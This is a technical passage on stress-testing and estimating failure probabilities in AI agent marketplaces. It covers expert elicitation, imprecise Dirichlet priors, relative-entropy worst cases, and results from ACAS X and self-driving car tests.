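The arithmetic mean makes sense if the testers believe that one expert is right but can't tell which. Each estimate then has an even chance of being correct, so the event's overall probability is the average of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. The geometric mean is more reasonable if both experts are estimating the same order of magnitude with random errors.

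The arithmetic mean depends very little on the lower estimate, so it barely moves if the second expert changes 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. One extreme answer can also dominate a panel's mean. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that errors in expert point forecasts are so fat-tailed that averaging them may not converge. With the geometric mean, one expert's answer of zero makes the panel's estimate zero, and AST can then never use that disturbance.

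Averaging the experts' quantiles is worse than averaging their distributions. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints produces a range of 5 to 6, which is outside both experts' ranges, while averaging the distributions keeps both ranges as possibilities.

### How often an update changes agents' behavior

The question "How often does a shared model update change how agents handle a request?" is too vague for an expert to answer. A better question is: "Take 1,000 recorded requests to confirm a paid booking. In what share of major updates does the new model deny at least 50 more of them than the previous version did?" Testers could find the answer by running the versions before and after each update on those requests.

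The testers can estimate how often bookings begin under a faulty version by breaking the problem into parts. In the example below, the number of updates and the four days match OpenAI's record with GPT-4o, and the other values are invented.

| Part | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Major updates per year | 5 | Release notes |
| Chance that an update adds at least 50 denials | 10% | Experts |
| Chance that the developer releases it anyway | 40% | Experts |
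| Days until the developer withdraws it | 4 | Past incidents |
| Share of hotel agents that use the model | 30% | Market data |

This gives 0.2 faulty releases a year, which are in use for a total of 0.8 days a year, or about 0.22% of the time. If bookings are spread evenly across hotel agents, about 1 in 1,500 begins with a faulty agent. The testers should draw the model's version once for all the agents that share it, so that a faulty version affects them together.

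Experts judge only two parts, and they may have seen examples of each. Asking about the parts also avoids presenting a complete story, which could lead experts into the conjunction fallacy. But the second question has to be conditional on the first, because developers' tests are more likely to catch a large change than a small one. Experts should therefore estimate the chance of release for updates that add at least 50 denials, not for updates in general. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, observes that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified.

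Averaging the experts' estimates of each part before multiplying can distort the result. Suppose one expert gives the two parts 50% and 2%, and another gives them 2% and 50%. Both believe that 1% of updates are faulty and get released. The arithmetic mean of each part is 26%, and the product is 6.8%, nearly seven times what either expert believes. Testers can avoid this by multiplying each expert's answers before averaging, or by using geometric means, which give 1% whether they pool before or after multiplying.

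Experts can also give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns. For example, experts on AI agents are more likely to remember the sycophantic version of GPT-4o than updates that changed nothing.

Seed questions are unusually easy to produce here. Testers can run old versions of a model on recorded requests, ask experts to predict the changes between versions, and score the predictions. The questions should cover many different updates, because the answers to twenty questions about one update all depend on what that update did. According to Calleo, if every pair of seed questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, then no matter how many there are, they provide no more information than about 15 independent questions.

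### Using experts to guide the search

Experts can help AST without giving any probabilities. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) tested a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. AST controlled the eight nearest vehicles, which could each change lanes left or right, accelerate, brake or do nothing, giving 390,625 combinations at every step. Du and Driggs-Campbell had no probability distribution over these combinations.

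One paper replaced the likelihood term with human judgments of danger. People labeled moments from simulated drives as dangerous or not, and a neural network learned to predict the labels. The search earned a reward for every moment that the network classified as dangerous. When the network's prediction was uncertain, the reward depended more on the distance to the car ahead. The paper doesn't identify the labelers, so despite its title, it is unclear how expert they were.

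The search found failures that involved more dangerous driving. In one of two starting situations, the median share of moments that were unsafe under a separate set of formal safety rules was 32%, up from 21% with a distance-based reward. But the search no longer finds the most likely failures, because a "dangerous" label describes what might happen next and doesn't indicate how often the situation arises.

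An expert might label every state in which a booking agent is about to pay again without having checked the first payment. Testers could use these labels to guide the search and still rank failures by likelihood. One way is to give each state a danger score based on the labels and reward only the change in score from one step to the next. Over a whole path, these rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score. If testers give every failure the same final score, the total is the same for all failing paths from the same start, so it can't change their ranking.

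### Recent estimates of AI risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. Assuming no new safeguards, they gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years.

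The estimate for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of experts, but not how accurate the experts are, which the study had no seed questions to test. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than experts who don't.

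Other projects have asked about narrower events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses IDEA, a modified Delphi procedure, to estimate how much language models help attackers at each step of a scenario. Experts can still disagree on narrower questions. In 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues asked two panels of cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker with a given language model was to develop working malware. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average.

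### Language models as the experts

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces the human panel with five copies of a language model, each playing a different kind of specialist, and checks the method in three ways.

The panels predicted the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, with one result hidden at a time. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation with the true results was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was about 5 percentage points. Without the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels were much less accurate, and the correlation became negative on two of the benchmarks. This suggests that the panels had been using relevant knowledge about the agents, not just patterns in the numbers.

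Third, they repeated three studies of human experts. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5.0 points on average, less than the two human panels differed from each other. But in a ransomware study, the models misread a question about ransom size. Most started from the average over all successful attacks, including those in which nobody paid. The mistake was visible in their written reasoning, and rewording the question more clearly largely fixed it.

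These results are strong for common events, but they provide little support for estimates of rare ones. An error of 5 percentage points is small when an agent succeeds half the time, but it makes the estimate 500 times too high when the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The models' stated ranges also contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Five copies of one model are not equivalent to five experts. After discussion, answers from different personas on the same model differed by only 0.5 percentage points, while answers from the same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat disagreement between models as a better sign of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to a panel of models and finds that seed questions can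 identify unreliable members. The weighting won't help with a mistake that all the models share.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* raises the further problem that using models to estimate the risk is circular, because they are built like the models that pose it. A panel of models might overlook a weakness in the hotel's agent because the panel has the same weakness.

### Forecasters and their record

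Testers could also ask superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, some workshop participants thought superforecasters could match specialists on certain questions, but others doubted this for new and highly technical ones. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. However, one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million, so the gap doesn't show which group is more accurate.

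Even a good record of forecasting AI progress is only indirect evidence about rare disturbances. Benchmark scores often follow trends that forecasters can extend, whereas faulty updates may follow no trend. Lorenz and Fritz add that people can score a forecast once the outcome is known, but that a single outcome is consistent with many underlying rates. For example, 100 bookings without a false denial fit a rate of 1 in 10,000 almost as well as a rate of 1 in a million. Faster progress might also lower or raise the rate, because it might make hotel agents deny fewer real bookings or lead hotels to trust them with more decisions.

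Estimates about AI can also go out of date quickly. An expert who judges the chance of a false denial is thinking of a particular generation of agents, so testers should record the model version with each answer and ask the expert again after a major update.

For agent ecosystems, I would trust experts most to list the steps that lead to a failure and to estimate conditional probabilities close to their own experience, such as whether a developer's tests would catch a certain change. I would put little trust in a direct estimate of "one in a million", since hardly any expert has seen enough cases to tell that from one in 10,000. If experts still differ by a factor of 100 after comparing their reasons, testers can keep their estimates as an interval instead of averaging them.

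## Searching with a set of priors instead of one

If testers keep an expert's estimates as intervals, AST has a set of disturbance models to search with, one for every combination of probabilities that the intervals allow. The most likely failure can differ from one model to another. Testers who use imprecise probabilities this way have to decide how wide to make the intervals and what to report when the models give different results.

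### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Suppose testers have 50 records in which a booking agent asked the hotel's agent to confirm a paid room, and the hotel's agent never denied the booking. Dividing 0 by 50 would rule out denials altogether. The builders of the radar model avoided such zeros by adding one to every count, which amounts to adding imaginary records to the real ones. If M real records contain m denials, and testers add s imaginary records of which a share t are denials, the estimated probability of a denial is

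(m + st) / (s + M)

The estimate depends on t, which has no neutral value. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) notes that the obvious choice, an equal share for every kind of event, depends on how someone groups the events. With one imaginary record for "denied" and one for "not denied", the estimate is 1/52, or 1.9%. If testers instead list nine kinds of denial and one of confirmation, with one imaginary record for each, the estimate rises to 9/60, or 15%.

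The imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley proposed in 1996, fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. The estimate becomes an interval:

from m / (s + M) to (m + s) / (s + M)

The lower end of the interval comes from counting none of the imaginary records as denials, and the upper end from counting all of them. With no denials in 50 records and s = 2, the interval runs from 0 to 2/52, or about 0.038. Bernard (2006) explains in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* that the interval stays the same however many categories testers divide the replies into.

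The interval covers the estimates that different priors give, but it may not contain the true rate. If the hotel's agent denied 5% of bookings, 50 records would still contain no denials about 8% of the time.

### How many imaginary records to add

The width of the interval is s/(s + M), so it falls from 1 to one half after s real records. Bernard explains that testers learn too quickly when s is close to zero, since a single record with a denial makes denials look certain, and that they never learn anything when s is huge. Walley suggested setting s to 1 or 2.

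Even s = 2 can be too small for events that nobody has seen. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, consider a system with four redundant components and 36 recorded failures, 35 of a single component and one of two components together. Before seeing the data, the analyst expected all four to fail together in 0.5% of cases. With s = 2, the 36 records cut that estimate to less than 0.03%, a drop the researchers consider far too fast.

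They solve this by giving s a range as well. They ask how many single failures the analyst would have to see before halving the upper probability of a joint failure, and they use ten as a reasonable answer. With s from 1 to 10, the estimate ranges from 0.014% to 0.109%. Testers of agents need this caution most for common causes, because a short log will usually contain no joint failures.

Mislabeled records cause a worse problem. If a language model sorts the hotel agent's replies into denials and confirmations, and any label has a small chance of being wrong, the interval for the true denial rate stays at 0 to 1 no matter how many records the testers collect. This happens because the set includes priors that put almost all their probability on the agent never denying a booking, and under those priors every recorded denial is probably a labeling error. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical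 Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) uses "near-ignorance" for sets like this, which allow any probability from 0 to 1 before the data arrive. Testers can avoid the problem by excluding extreme values of t, but they need some prior knowledge to justify the exclusion.

### Operational profiles for language models

The same formula can estimate the shares in an operational profile. Suppose a booking agent fails on 1% of new bookings and 20% of refunds. If refunds are 10% of its requests, it fails on 2.9% of all requests. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it would fail on 10.5%.

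*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds profiles into a method called HIP-LLM. The method divides tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and domains into subdomains, such as Python and C++. Evidence from one subdomain informs the estimates for others in the same domain, and the profile sets the weights for the overall result. The method then gives the chance that a model completes its next n tasks without a failure, which falls quickly as n grows. A model that succeeds on 99% of tasks has only a 37% chance of completing 100 in a row.

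HIP-LLM uses a set of priors at every level and reports the resulting range, or envelope. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads three times in ten flips. With a prior equivalent to two imaginary heads and two imaginary tails, the estimated probability of heads is 36%. They then let each of those imaginary counts vary from 1 to 3 and report a range of 31% to 38%, but the full range is 29% (one imaginary head and three tails) to 43% (three heads and one tail).

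The method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session without memory. The researchers say that agentic workflows, in which memory or tools connect one task to the next, need a different kind of model. The method therefore excludes much of what happens in an agent ecosystem.

### Three models and a vote

*More Agents, More Reliable?*, a November 2026 paper by Burkay Tunctürk and three colleagues, extends HIP-LLM to systems with several agents. A Bayesian network combines the individual agents' envelopes into one for the whole system.

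The test case is a pipeline that looks up the hazard statements the European Chemicals Agency lists for a substance. One agent finds the substance's page, another turns it into images, and a third reads the hazard codes from the images. The researchers tested only the third step, using saved pages. They gave the same images to three models and kept every code that a majority reported.

The researchers submitted nine substances ten times to each model, making 270 calls, and excluded three that failed because of server errors. Two of the substances have one hazard statement and seven have several. They declared a profile of 20% for the first kind and 80% for the second. They had no usage log to estimate the profile from, so they did not use the imprecise Dirichlet formula they provide for this purpose.

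| | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Envelope for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from the actual votes | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

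Voting protected well against the worst model but did not clearly beat the best one. The calculated envelope is slightly pessimistic in principle, because the network counts a failure whenever two models are wrong, even if they omit different codes and each can be outvoted on the code it omits.

The software that counts the votes can also fail. If it fails with probability v, and at least two models fail with probability f, the whole system fails with probability v + (1 − v)f. Better models can reduce f, but the total never falls below v. The table assumes v is 0.1%. If v is 5%, the envelope for the vote is 8.3% to 10.8%, and its lower end is no better than Gemini's. If v is 10%, the envelope is 13.1% to 15.5%, which is worse than using Gemini alone.

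The only system failure that the researchers observed in the tests was one failed vote, and it had a different cause. A server error removed Gemini's answer, so the other two models had to agree, but Qwen left out a code. The network does not include this fallback, so a search over it could not have found the failure.

They also tested how much the profile matters by letting the share of single-statement substances vary from 0.05 to 0.35 instead of fixing it at 0.20. The envelope widened from .0264 to .0382. Uncertainty about the agents still accounted for .0264 of that width, so testing the agents further would help more than studying how people use the system. That comparison depends on the range the researchers chose for the profile. Under the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2, a range 0.30 wide corresponds to a log of fewer than five substances, so even a small log would narrow it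 considerably.

All these envelopes are probably too narrow, because the ten calls about each substance are not independent. When the researchers counted each substance only once, the envelope for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4–33.5%, and the calculated envelope for the vote widened to 4.8–40.7%. The data cover only nine hand-picked substances, which are not enough to determine whether GPT-5-mini or the vote is more reliable.

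### The worst case within a plausibility limit

Tunctürk's team calculated a failure rate without searching for failures, whereas financial stress testers search for them and have worked out how to limit the search by plausibility. Regulators want banks to test themselves against scenarios that are severe but plausible, and people often choose these scenarios by hand. *Severe but plausible* criticizes the US Federal Reserve for offering no way to measure the plausibility of the scenarios it used during the COVID-19 crisis. Vallotto (2025) has since proposed indicators for EU-wide tests, including some that compare a scenario with history.

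Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, search for the largest loss among all scenarios within a chosen distance of the average. They use the Mahalanobis distance:

d(r) = √[(r − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (r − μ)]

r is a list of values, such as an interest rate and an exchange rate, and μ is the list of their averages. C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each value varies and how the values vary together. The distance is roughly the number of standard deviations between r and μ, adjusted for correlation.

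For example, suppose the delays of the payment tool and the hotel's agent have a correlation of 0.8. If both delays are two standard deviations longer than usual, the distance is 2.1. If one is two standard deviations longer and the other is two shorter, the distance is 6.3. With a limit of 3, the search could use only the first combination.

Breuer and colleagues tested the method on loans worth €1 million, with an expected profit of about €16,000. For loans in Swiss francs, a hand-picked scenario in which the economy shrank by 3% barely changed the profit, although the scenario's distance was 5.42. The worst scenario at the same distance caused a loss of about €98,000.

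The limit also affects what kind of scenario the search finds. For the riskier borrowers, the worst case within a distance of 2 was a weaker franc, which slightly reduced the bank's income. Within a distance of 4, it was a stronger franc, which made borrowers default and cost the bank €26,000. Within 6, the loss was €136,000. A tester who used only the smallest limit would have prepared for a weaker franc and missed the larger losses from a stronger one.

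Earlier methods limited the search to a region containing, say, 95% of the probability. The worst loss then depended on how many variables the analyst used. In one example, describing the same bonds with 310 variables instead of 150 made the worst loss 1.4 times as large. Limiting the search to a fixed Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem. The distance also doesn't depend on whether time is measured in seconds or milliseconds.

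This method can still rank failures differently depending on whether a quantity is measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale. In the earlier example with lognormal payment delays, one failure required a delay of 0.2 seconds or less and another required 4 seconds or more. The fast failure is closer to the average in seconds (0.67 standard deviations against 1.09), but the slow one is closer in log-seconds (1.39 against 1.61). The method also requires numerical data, so it can't be applied to a hotel agent's replies, which have no average.

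### Limits on whole distributions

Relative entropy works for replies too, because it compares two distributions rather than two lists of numbers. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, start with a reference distribution P, which is the best available guess, and consider every alternative Q whose relative entropy is at most k:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln[Q(x)/P(x)] ≤ k

The relative entropy is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The search is for the permitted alternative with the highest expected loss. In ordinary cases, the solution multiplies each P(x) by e^(θL(x)), where L(x) is the loss from outcome x, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number θ is as large as the limit allows.

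The following example uses invented losses and a limit of 0.076, which makes θ equal to 0.1.

| Hotel agent's reply | Loss | Reference | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the room | $0 | 90% | 83.8% |
| Asks for the dates again | $1 | 9% | 9.3% |
| Denies the booking | $20 | 1% | 6.9% |
| Expected loss | | $0.29 | $1.47 |

The worst-case distribution increases denials the most, because they cause the largest losses. Testers could still mistake it for the reference. If the agent followed the worst-case distribution, they would typically need about 40 replies before the evidence favored it over the reference by 20 to 1.

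AST searches for the most likely way to reach a failure, while a financial stress test searches for the worst outcome among plausible scenarios. Breuer and Csiszár show that two similar problems about distributions normally have the same solution. The Q with the highest expected loss within a given distance of the reference is also the closest Q to the reference with that expected loss. Testers can therefore trace the whole trade-off between severity and plausibility by solving either problem repeatedly.

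Csiszár and Breuer (2015), in *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models*, also prove that distributions with nearly the worst expected loss all lie close to the same solution. A search that stops slightly early should therefore find roughly the right distribution. The result does not apply to single failure paths, because two unrelated paths can easily have nearly the same probability.

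### What to report when the priors disagree

Suppose three events would each cause a different failure of the booking agent, and testers have separate records for each. The intervals use s = 2.

| Event | Seen in the records | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment times out | 30 of 1,000 | 3.0% to 3.2% | $20 |
| Hotel's agent denies the booking | 0 of 50 | 0% to 3.8% | $300 |
| Hotel's agent quotes a wrong price | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% to 0.3% | $50 |

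One option is to report every failure that is the most likely under at least one prior. Here, those failures are the timeout and the denial. The wrong price is never the most likely, because its highest probability is below the timeout's lowest. This option suits testers looking for failures they may have underestimated.

Testers who can fix only one thing may prefer a failure that ranks high under every prior. The timeout always ranks first or second, but the denial might never happen. This option favors problems that testers already know about, because the range for an event with no records always starts at zero.

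Both options ignore how severe each failure is. Testers can instead plot severity against likelihood, leaving a failure off the curve only if another is both more severe and more likely. If denials have a probability of 3.8%, they are more severe and more likely than the other two failures, so only they belong on the curve. If the probability is 0.05%, all three failures belong on it, including the wrong price, which neither option would report. With a set of priors, the curve becomes a band, and testers should leave out a failure only if another is both more severe and more likely under every prior.

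Comparing the ends of two intervals can mislead when the failures share an uncertain cause. Suppose the probability of a faulty update is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, and the update causes one failure half the time and another a tenth of the time. The failures' intervals overlap, but the first failure is five times as likely as the second under every prior. Testers should therefore compare failures under one prior at a time.

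Scoring each disturbance by its upper probability is a simple way to run AST with intervals, but it can overstate the probability of a whole path. If 50 records contain neither a denial nor a cancellation, each has an upper probability of 2/52, which counts both of the prior's two imaginary records as that disturbance. A path that needs one of each, drawn from the same distribution, would then score about 0.0015. But the two imaginary records can't both be denials and both be cancellations. The path is most probable when one is a denial and the other is a cancellation, which gives about 0.0004, so the simple score is four times too high.

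Running a full search for every prior would take a lot of computation, but testers can save the failing paths from a few searches and rescore them under many priors. Rescoring only requires multiplying the new probabilities along each saved path, with no further simulation. It can't find failures that the original searches all missed, so those searches should use priors that differ as much as the set allows.

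### Events with zero probability

A relative-entropy limit excludes any event that the reference distribution gives zero probability. *Systematic and Systemic Stress Tests* (Summer and Breuer, 2019) defines the relative entropy as infinite in that case, because the formula would divide by zero. If the reference distribution comes from old logs, no limit is large enough to include an update that lets the hotel's agent hire other agents.

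Breuer and Csiszár raise this objection themselves and reply that testers can extend the set with distributions that give nearly the same expected values as those already in it, which hardly changes the measured risk. This is a good answer for small technical gaps, such as approximating a smooth curve with separate points, but not for a new kind of event that could cause a large loss, because adding such an event would change the expected loss.

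A better reply is to give the event a tiny probability in the reference distribution. If that probability is one in a billion, a limit of 0.013 is enough for the worst case to raise it to one in a thousand. If it is one in a trillion, the limit still only needs to be 0.020, so the exact probability matters much less than whether it is zero.

Other measures of distance allow some probability to move to events that have zero probability under the reference distribution. For the measures Breuer and Csiszár consider for this purpose, every distribution made up entirely of such events is equally far from the reference. A search using these measures could therefore include an absurd event as easily as a believable one.

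### Sets that are too wide to rank anything

If the limit is 4.6, the set includes a distribution in which the hotel's agent denies every booking, even though the reference rate is 1%. Any other event with a reference probability of at least 1% is also certain under some prior in the set, so the set can't be used to rank these events. A thousand events that have never occurred in 50 records can't be ranked either, because they all have the same interval, from 0 to 3.8%.

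Large losses can make even a narrow set of priors useless. If losses follow an uncapped lognormal distribution, the worst expected loss is infinite for every limit above zero on the set's width. Testers can avoid this by capping the loss, for example at the card's credit limit.

Defenders of imprecise probability reply that being unable to rank the events is informative, since a single prior would have produced a ranking that the evidence doesn't support. Testers can also use it to decide what to measure. In the example with three events, they could send the hotel's agent another 950 requests. If it denied none of them, the interval for a denial would shrink to between 0 and 0.2%, and the timeout would be the most likely failure under every prior.

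When testers can't run more tests, they can choose the action with the best worst case, a rule that Breuer and Csiszár connect with research on cautious decision-makers. The rule can be too cautious. Fixing the timeout leaves a combined failure rate of up to 4.1%, while fixing the denial leaves at most 3.5%. Testers following the rule would therefore fix the denial, which nobody has ever seen, before a timeout that happened 30 times. They could reasonably decide not to follow it, especially when they could easily run 950 more requests.

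### Choosing the size of the set

Using a set of priors means choosing how many to include instead of choosing one. Breuer and Csiszár say that somebody has to choose k by hand, and the same is true of s. In the example with three events, the result depends on which of Walley's two suggested values is used for s. With s = 1, the upper probability of a denial is 1/51, or 2.0%, so the timeout always comes first, but with s = 2 the denial can come first.

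Testers can at least choose s and k in terms that other people, such as engineers, can question. For s, they can ask how many uneventful records would persuade an analyst to halve an upper probability. For k, they can ask how many records it would take to tell the worst case from the reference, as with the 40 replies above.

They can also report the size at which the ranking changes. Here the denial can overtake the timeout once s exceeds about 1.5. Readers who would set s below that can start with the timeout, and others should ask for further tests of the hotel's agent.

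## How the choice of prior changes which failures are reported

Two testers with the same records can disagree about which failure of the booking agent to fix first if one sets s to 1 and the other sets it to 2. Real evidence of this kind of dependence comes from aviation, where Lee and colleagues tested one collision avoidance system with two models of how encounters begin.

### Two sets of aircraft encounters

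The system was a prototype of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the older TCAS. Both systems track nearby aircraft and tell pilots to climb, descend or stay level. Lee and colleagues defined a failure as a near-collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Searches from 100 starting situations with two aircraft found near-collisions in 18, and searches from 100 with three aircraft found them in 25. These figures don't isolate the effect of a third aircraft, because the searches differed in other ways. The two-aircraft encounters started from the radar-based encounter model, whereas the three aircraft started from the hand-designed circle and would have met after about 40 seconds if nobody had intervened. Each two-aircraft search also ran 2,000 simulations, compared with 1,000 for three aircraft.

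AST looks for the worst outcome that can follow from each starting situation, so neither 18% nor 25% is an accident rate. In about six million ordinary simulations based on the radar model, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters. The results of ordinary simulation also depend on the model. Across three sets of encounters that Lee and colleagues quote, the rate for that version ranged from 1.7 to 187 per 10,000, and its improvement over TCAS ranged from 17% to 54%.

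The starting positions also affected which kinds of failure appeared. Some two-aircraft near-collisions involved a plane turning at about 1.5 times the standard rate. The three-aircraft tests produced no failures of this kind, which Lee and colleagues attribute to how they placed the aircraft. Someone who read only the three-aircraft results might conclude that ACAS X copes well with fast turns.

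The search found other failures too easily, including sudden climbs and dives that real traffic alerts would have made rarer. It also found near-collisions in which a pilot first maneuvered opposite to the instruction and then obeyed it. Real pilots rarely do this, but simulated pilots follow their original plan for five seconds before responding, and the model draws that plan independently of the instruction. A descent is therefore as likely just after a "climb" instruction as at any other time.

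After the delay, the simulated pilots obey perfectly, so the search could never return a near-collision caused by a pilot who ignored the instruction. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, an air traffic management partnership, describes two pilot models for the European validation of ACAS X. One responds as the system expects, and the other covers the broader range of ways real pilots respond. Testers who search with both can see which failures depend on the assumption that pilots respond as expected.

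### Densities from different encounters

In one three-aircraft near-collision, all three pilots received ACAS X instructions to hold the same climb rate. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and an aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others fly around it. Here all three received conflicting messages, so they did not separate vertically. The developers already knew about this rare flaw and were working on it, so finding it is good evidence that AST can detect real weaknesses.

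Lee and colleagues give this three-aircraft encounter a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. They give a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for a two-aircraft near-collision in which the planes crossed in altitude before one pilot had responded. The three-aircraft figure is about 100 billion times larger, but we can't conclude from this that the three-aircraft failure is more common.

Like any AST score, each density does not account for how often its starting situation occurs. Suppose one failure has a probability of 1 in 100 from a starting situation that occurs once in a million flights, and another has a probability of 1 in 10,000 from a situation that occurs once in 100 flights. The first failure is 100 times as likely as the second when each is judged from its starting situation, but 100 times less likely over all flights. Three aircraft converging on one point from equal angles must be a very rare start, and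 because Lee and colleagues designed that arrangement by hand, they have no frequency by which to multiply the density.

The encounters also contain different numbers of random quantities. A third aircraft adds another pilot's commands, and a pilot following an instruction no longer has a random climb rate. When two densities come from different numbers of continuous draws, a change of units can change which density is larger. The densities are therefore most useful for comparing paths that begin from the same situation and draw the same random quantities.

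### Three failures in a marketplace

The aircraft tests changed several things at once, so a smaller example shows the effect of the prior more clearly. Suppose many booking agents and hotel agents trade in an online marketplace, and a guest can end up paying twice in three ways:

- **Failure A:** a shared model update has made the agents mistake paid orders for unpaid ones (probability u), and the marketplace's review misses the mistake (0.5).
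- **Failure B:** the booking agent, the hotel's agent and the payment agent each make an error on the same order (q each).
- **Failure C:** the guest makes two unusual requests in one order, such as splitting the payment between cards and then changing the dates (r each).

If the events are independent and everything else goes normally, the probabilities are 0.5u, q³ and r². The table gives them under three priors that reasonable testers might choose.

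| | Updates are often faulty | Updates are rarely faulty | Users are often unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| q | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| r | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| Failure A | **5 × 10⁻⁵** | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Failure B | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | **8 × 10⁻⁶** | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Failure C | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | **2.5 × 10⁻⁵** |

The agents, the marketplace and the search are the same in all three columns, but AST would return a different failure in each. The developers would probably respond differently to each one. After a report of A, they might delay updates until they had tested them. After B, they might add a cross-check between agents, and after C, they might send unusual orders to a person.

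A and B are equally likely when 0.5u = q³, or u = 2q³. If q is 0.02, this happens at u = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. AST returns the faulty update when u is above that value and the three errors when u is below it.

Either A or B can lead, depending on how testers define u. With OpenAI's record for GPT-4o, B leads if u is the chance that a faulty update arrives during a three-minute booking, but A leads by a factor of nearly 700 if u is the chance that an order takes place while a faulty version is in use.

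AST would still score B at q³ if errors by any three of ten agents were enough to cause B, even though 120 equivalent paths would then lead to it.

### Changing the reward

Testers can change which failures are reported without changing the disturbance model. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) tested a simulated self-driving car approaching a crosswalk. The search controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. It kept returning collisions that the car could not have avoided, and most of them were similar.

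To deal with the unavoidable collisions, the researchers changed what counts as a failure. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines safe distances and how each party must respond once a situation becomes dangerous. A collision counted only if the car broke the rules for more than a chosen share of the run. They also changed the reward, replacing the distance between car and pedestrian with a measure of how much of the run the car spent breaking the rules.

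The comparison used 1,000 sequences of disturbances from the search trained with each reward. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one case, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove by. With the new reward, the car broke the rules in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, it failed to stop for a pedestrian because of sensor noise, a fault engineers can work on.

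Under the new definition, the search reports only collisions that were partly the car's fault, so its results don't show that such collisions are common. The rules also contain numbers that somebody has to choose, such as the response time, which the researchers set to zero. They warn that these numbers affect which types of failure the search finds. Testers of a marketplace would have to write the rules as well, and decide, for example, whether a booking agent is at fault if it trusts a hotel that lies.

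To address the repetition, Corso, Du and colleagues gave each failure a bonus that was larger the more its path differed from those of the best failures found so far. They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians, running both searches for the same number of iterations.

| Cause of failure | Ordinary reward | Reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
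| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows too closely | 0 | 6 |

The difference is large, though it comes from a single scenario. All 25 failures from the ordinary search involved a pedestrian approaching a car that had stopped well short of the crosswalk, so an engineer who saw only those would have learned nothing about how the cars brake or follow each other.

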